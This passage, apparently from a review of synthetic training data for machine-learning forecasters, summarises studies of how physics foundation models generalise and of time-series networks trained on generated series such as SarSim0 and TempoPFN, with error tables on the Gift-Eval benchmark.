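Physics foundation models are networks, such as Walrus, pretrained on simulations of many equations in the hope that they will work on new ones. *Do Physics Foundation Models Learn Generalizable Physics?* (Chu, Liu et al., 2026) tested five such architectures on eight kinds of simulated dynamics, including waves, turbulence and chemical reactions. It varied two properties of the test data: how much the system changes from one frame to the next, and how complicated its starting pattern is. Each property had five levels, giving 25 test regimes, and the training data came from only three of them.

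They then compared three training sets of equal size, one with mostly simple examples, one balanced, and one with mostly complex examples. The table compares the mostly simple set with the mostly complex one. "Damage" is a model's error divided by its error in the regimes it trained on.

| Test regimes | Error, mostly simple training | Error, mostly complex training | Damage, mostly simple | Damage, mostly complex |
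|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seen in training | 0.240 | 0.224 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Starting pattern outside the range | 0.304 | 0.288 | 2.40 | 2.66 |
| Change per frame outside the range | 0.436 | 0.424 | 4.33 | 4.98 |

The more complex mixture lowered the error everywhere, but by 7% in the training regimes and only 3% where the change per frame was outside the range. Chu and colleagues conclude that better training data only partly solves the problem. The damage figures rose even though the forecasts improved, because the error fell faster in the training regimes than elsewhere. These figures are also averages of ratios, so a few equations with very small training errors can dominate them. Under the balanced mixture, the median damage for an unfamiliar change per frame was 1.9, while the mean was 4.8.

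The benchmark is limited evidence against wide ranges because all three mixtures drew on the same three regimes in different proportions, and none widened the range to include the test conditions. The result shows that changing the proportions of the simulations does not make up for leaving out those conditions. On the tokamak, by contrast, the synthetic data included the unusual plasma shapes, and pretraining lowered the error on them.

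Chu and colleagues also compared pretrained models with models of the same size trained from scratch. The pretrained model had the higher error in 15 of the 40 combinations of architecture and dynamics, and the average gain from pretraining was −2.3%. On one of the easiest equations, one pretrained model had almost three times the error of its from-scratch baseline. Since both training and test data were simulated, differences between simulators and sensors cannot explain these higher errors. Pretraining on many kinds of physics may still leave out what a particular forecast needs.

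### Training on generic series alone

The most extreme way to widen the range is to drop the simulator of the target system and train forecasters on broad families of artificial series. *The Simulacrum* (2026) describes this approach as domain randomization applied to time series. The researcher chooses the mechanisms, parameter ranges and disturbances, and hopes that real series resemble some of the generated ones.

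Oreshkin, Jauhari and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-shot Forecasting by Simulation Alone*, built SarSim0, a program that generates simulated time series. Its core is a standard statistical formula in which each value depends on recent values, values one season earlier and random shocks. Coefficients drawn at random usually make such a series grow without limit, so SarSim0 draws them only from the region where the series stays stable. Seasons can be any length up to 52 steps. The program also combines two series to produce double cycles, such as a daily rhythm that is stronger on weekdays, and adds bursts and heavy-tailed noise. Oreshkin and colleagues trained several networks on about a billion of these series and tested them on real data without fine-tuning.

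*TempoPFN* (Moroshan, Siems and colleagues, 2025) used ten generators instead of one. These include generators for seasonal curves, step functions, spikes and sawtooth waves, as well as audio synthesis and a random process that drifts back towards a changing average and sometimes switches its behaviour.

Both groups used Gift-Eval, a benchmark of 23 real datasets that includes electricity use, weather and transformer temperatures. Each score is the model's error divided by the error of a forecast that repeats the last season, so lower is better. CRPS measures error across the whole range of predicted outcomes, and MASE measures the error of the single best guess.

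| Forecaster | Training data | CRPS | MASE |
|---|---|---|---|
| TempoPFN | ten synthetic generators | 0.533 | 0.788 |
| PatchTST | SarSim0 | 0.573 | 0.837 |
| PatchTST | each dataset's own real data | 0.587 | 0.848 |
| Chronos-Small | mostly real series | 0.662 | 0.892 |
| PatchTST | KernelSynth, an older generator | 0.702 | 0.977 |
| AutoARIMA | fitted to each test series | 0.912 | 1.074 |
| PatchTST | ForecastPFN, an older generator | 1.060 | 1.346 |

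PatchTST did slightly better after training only on SarSim0's simulated series than after training on each dataset's real data, whereas no simulation-only network in RealPDEBench matched its real-data counterpart on pointwise accuracy in the water flows. AutoARIMA, which fits essentially the same formula that SarSim0 uses to generate its series, was much less accurate than the SarSim0-trained PatchTST. On a second benchmark of mostly short business and economic series, AutoARIMA had a lower error (MASE) than every network trained on SarSim0.

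A synthetic training set is useful only if it contains the right patterns. The same PatchTST network had a MASE between 0.837 and 1.346, depending on the generator. When Oreshkin and colleagues removed the double cycles, MASE rose from 0.838 to 0.926 with the same amount of training. Moroshan and colleagues trained a different kind of network on their synthetic series and got almost the same CRPS, 0.581 against 0.577. Removing their mean-reverting random process raised CRPS to 0.729. The best single generator scored 0.600, so mixing generators also helped.

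These results seem to contradict Cazaux and colleagues, who found that generic synthetic series usually made forecasts worse. One likely reason is that the SarSim0 version of PatchTST takes up to 4,096 past readings, enough to infer what kind of series it is forecasting, as the cooling network infers *k*. Cazaux and colleagues also added series from one generator at a time to real training sets and trained for only ten epochs, whereas Oreshkin and colleagues used hundreds of thousands of updates on a much broader set.

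#### Patterns that the generators miss

Oreshkin and colleagues searched a large set of real monthly series for windows unlike anything SarSim0 produces. The most unusual windows contained abrupt changes of level, breaks in the trend, isolated spikes and outages that do not follow the season. These patterns are common in sensor records, where a recalibration shifts every later reading and a lost connection can look like a sudden drop to zero. SarSim0 also has no external inputs, so a network cannot learn from it how a boiler's temperature responds to its fuel valve.

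TempoPFN includes generators for steps and spikes, and removing either one raised the CRPS by 11 to 12%. Moroshan and colleagues found that the model did best on irregular, bursty series, such as the load on cloud servers, and worst on frequent readings with several overlapping cycles. On long forecasts of electricity use at 15-minute intervals, its CRPS was 54% higher than that of TiRex, a model trained partly on real data. The researchers suggest adding a generator with richer overlapping cycles.
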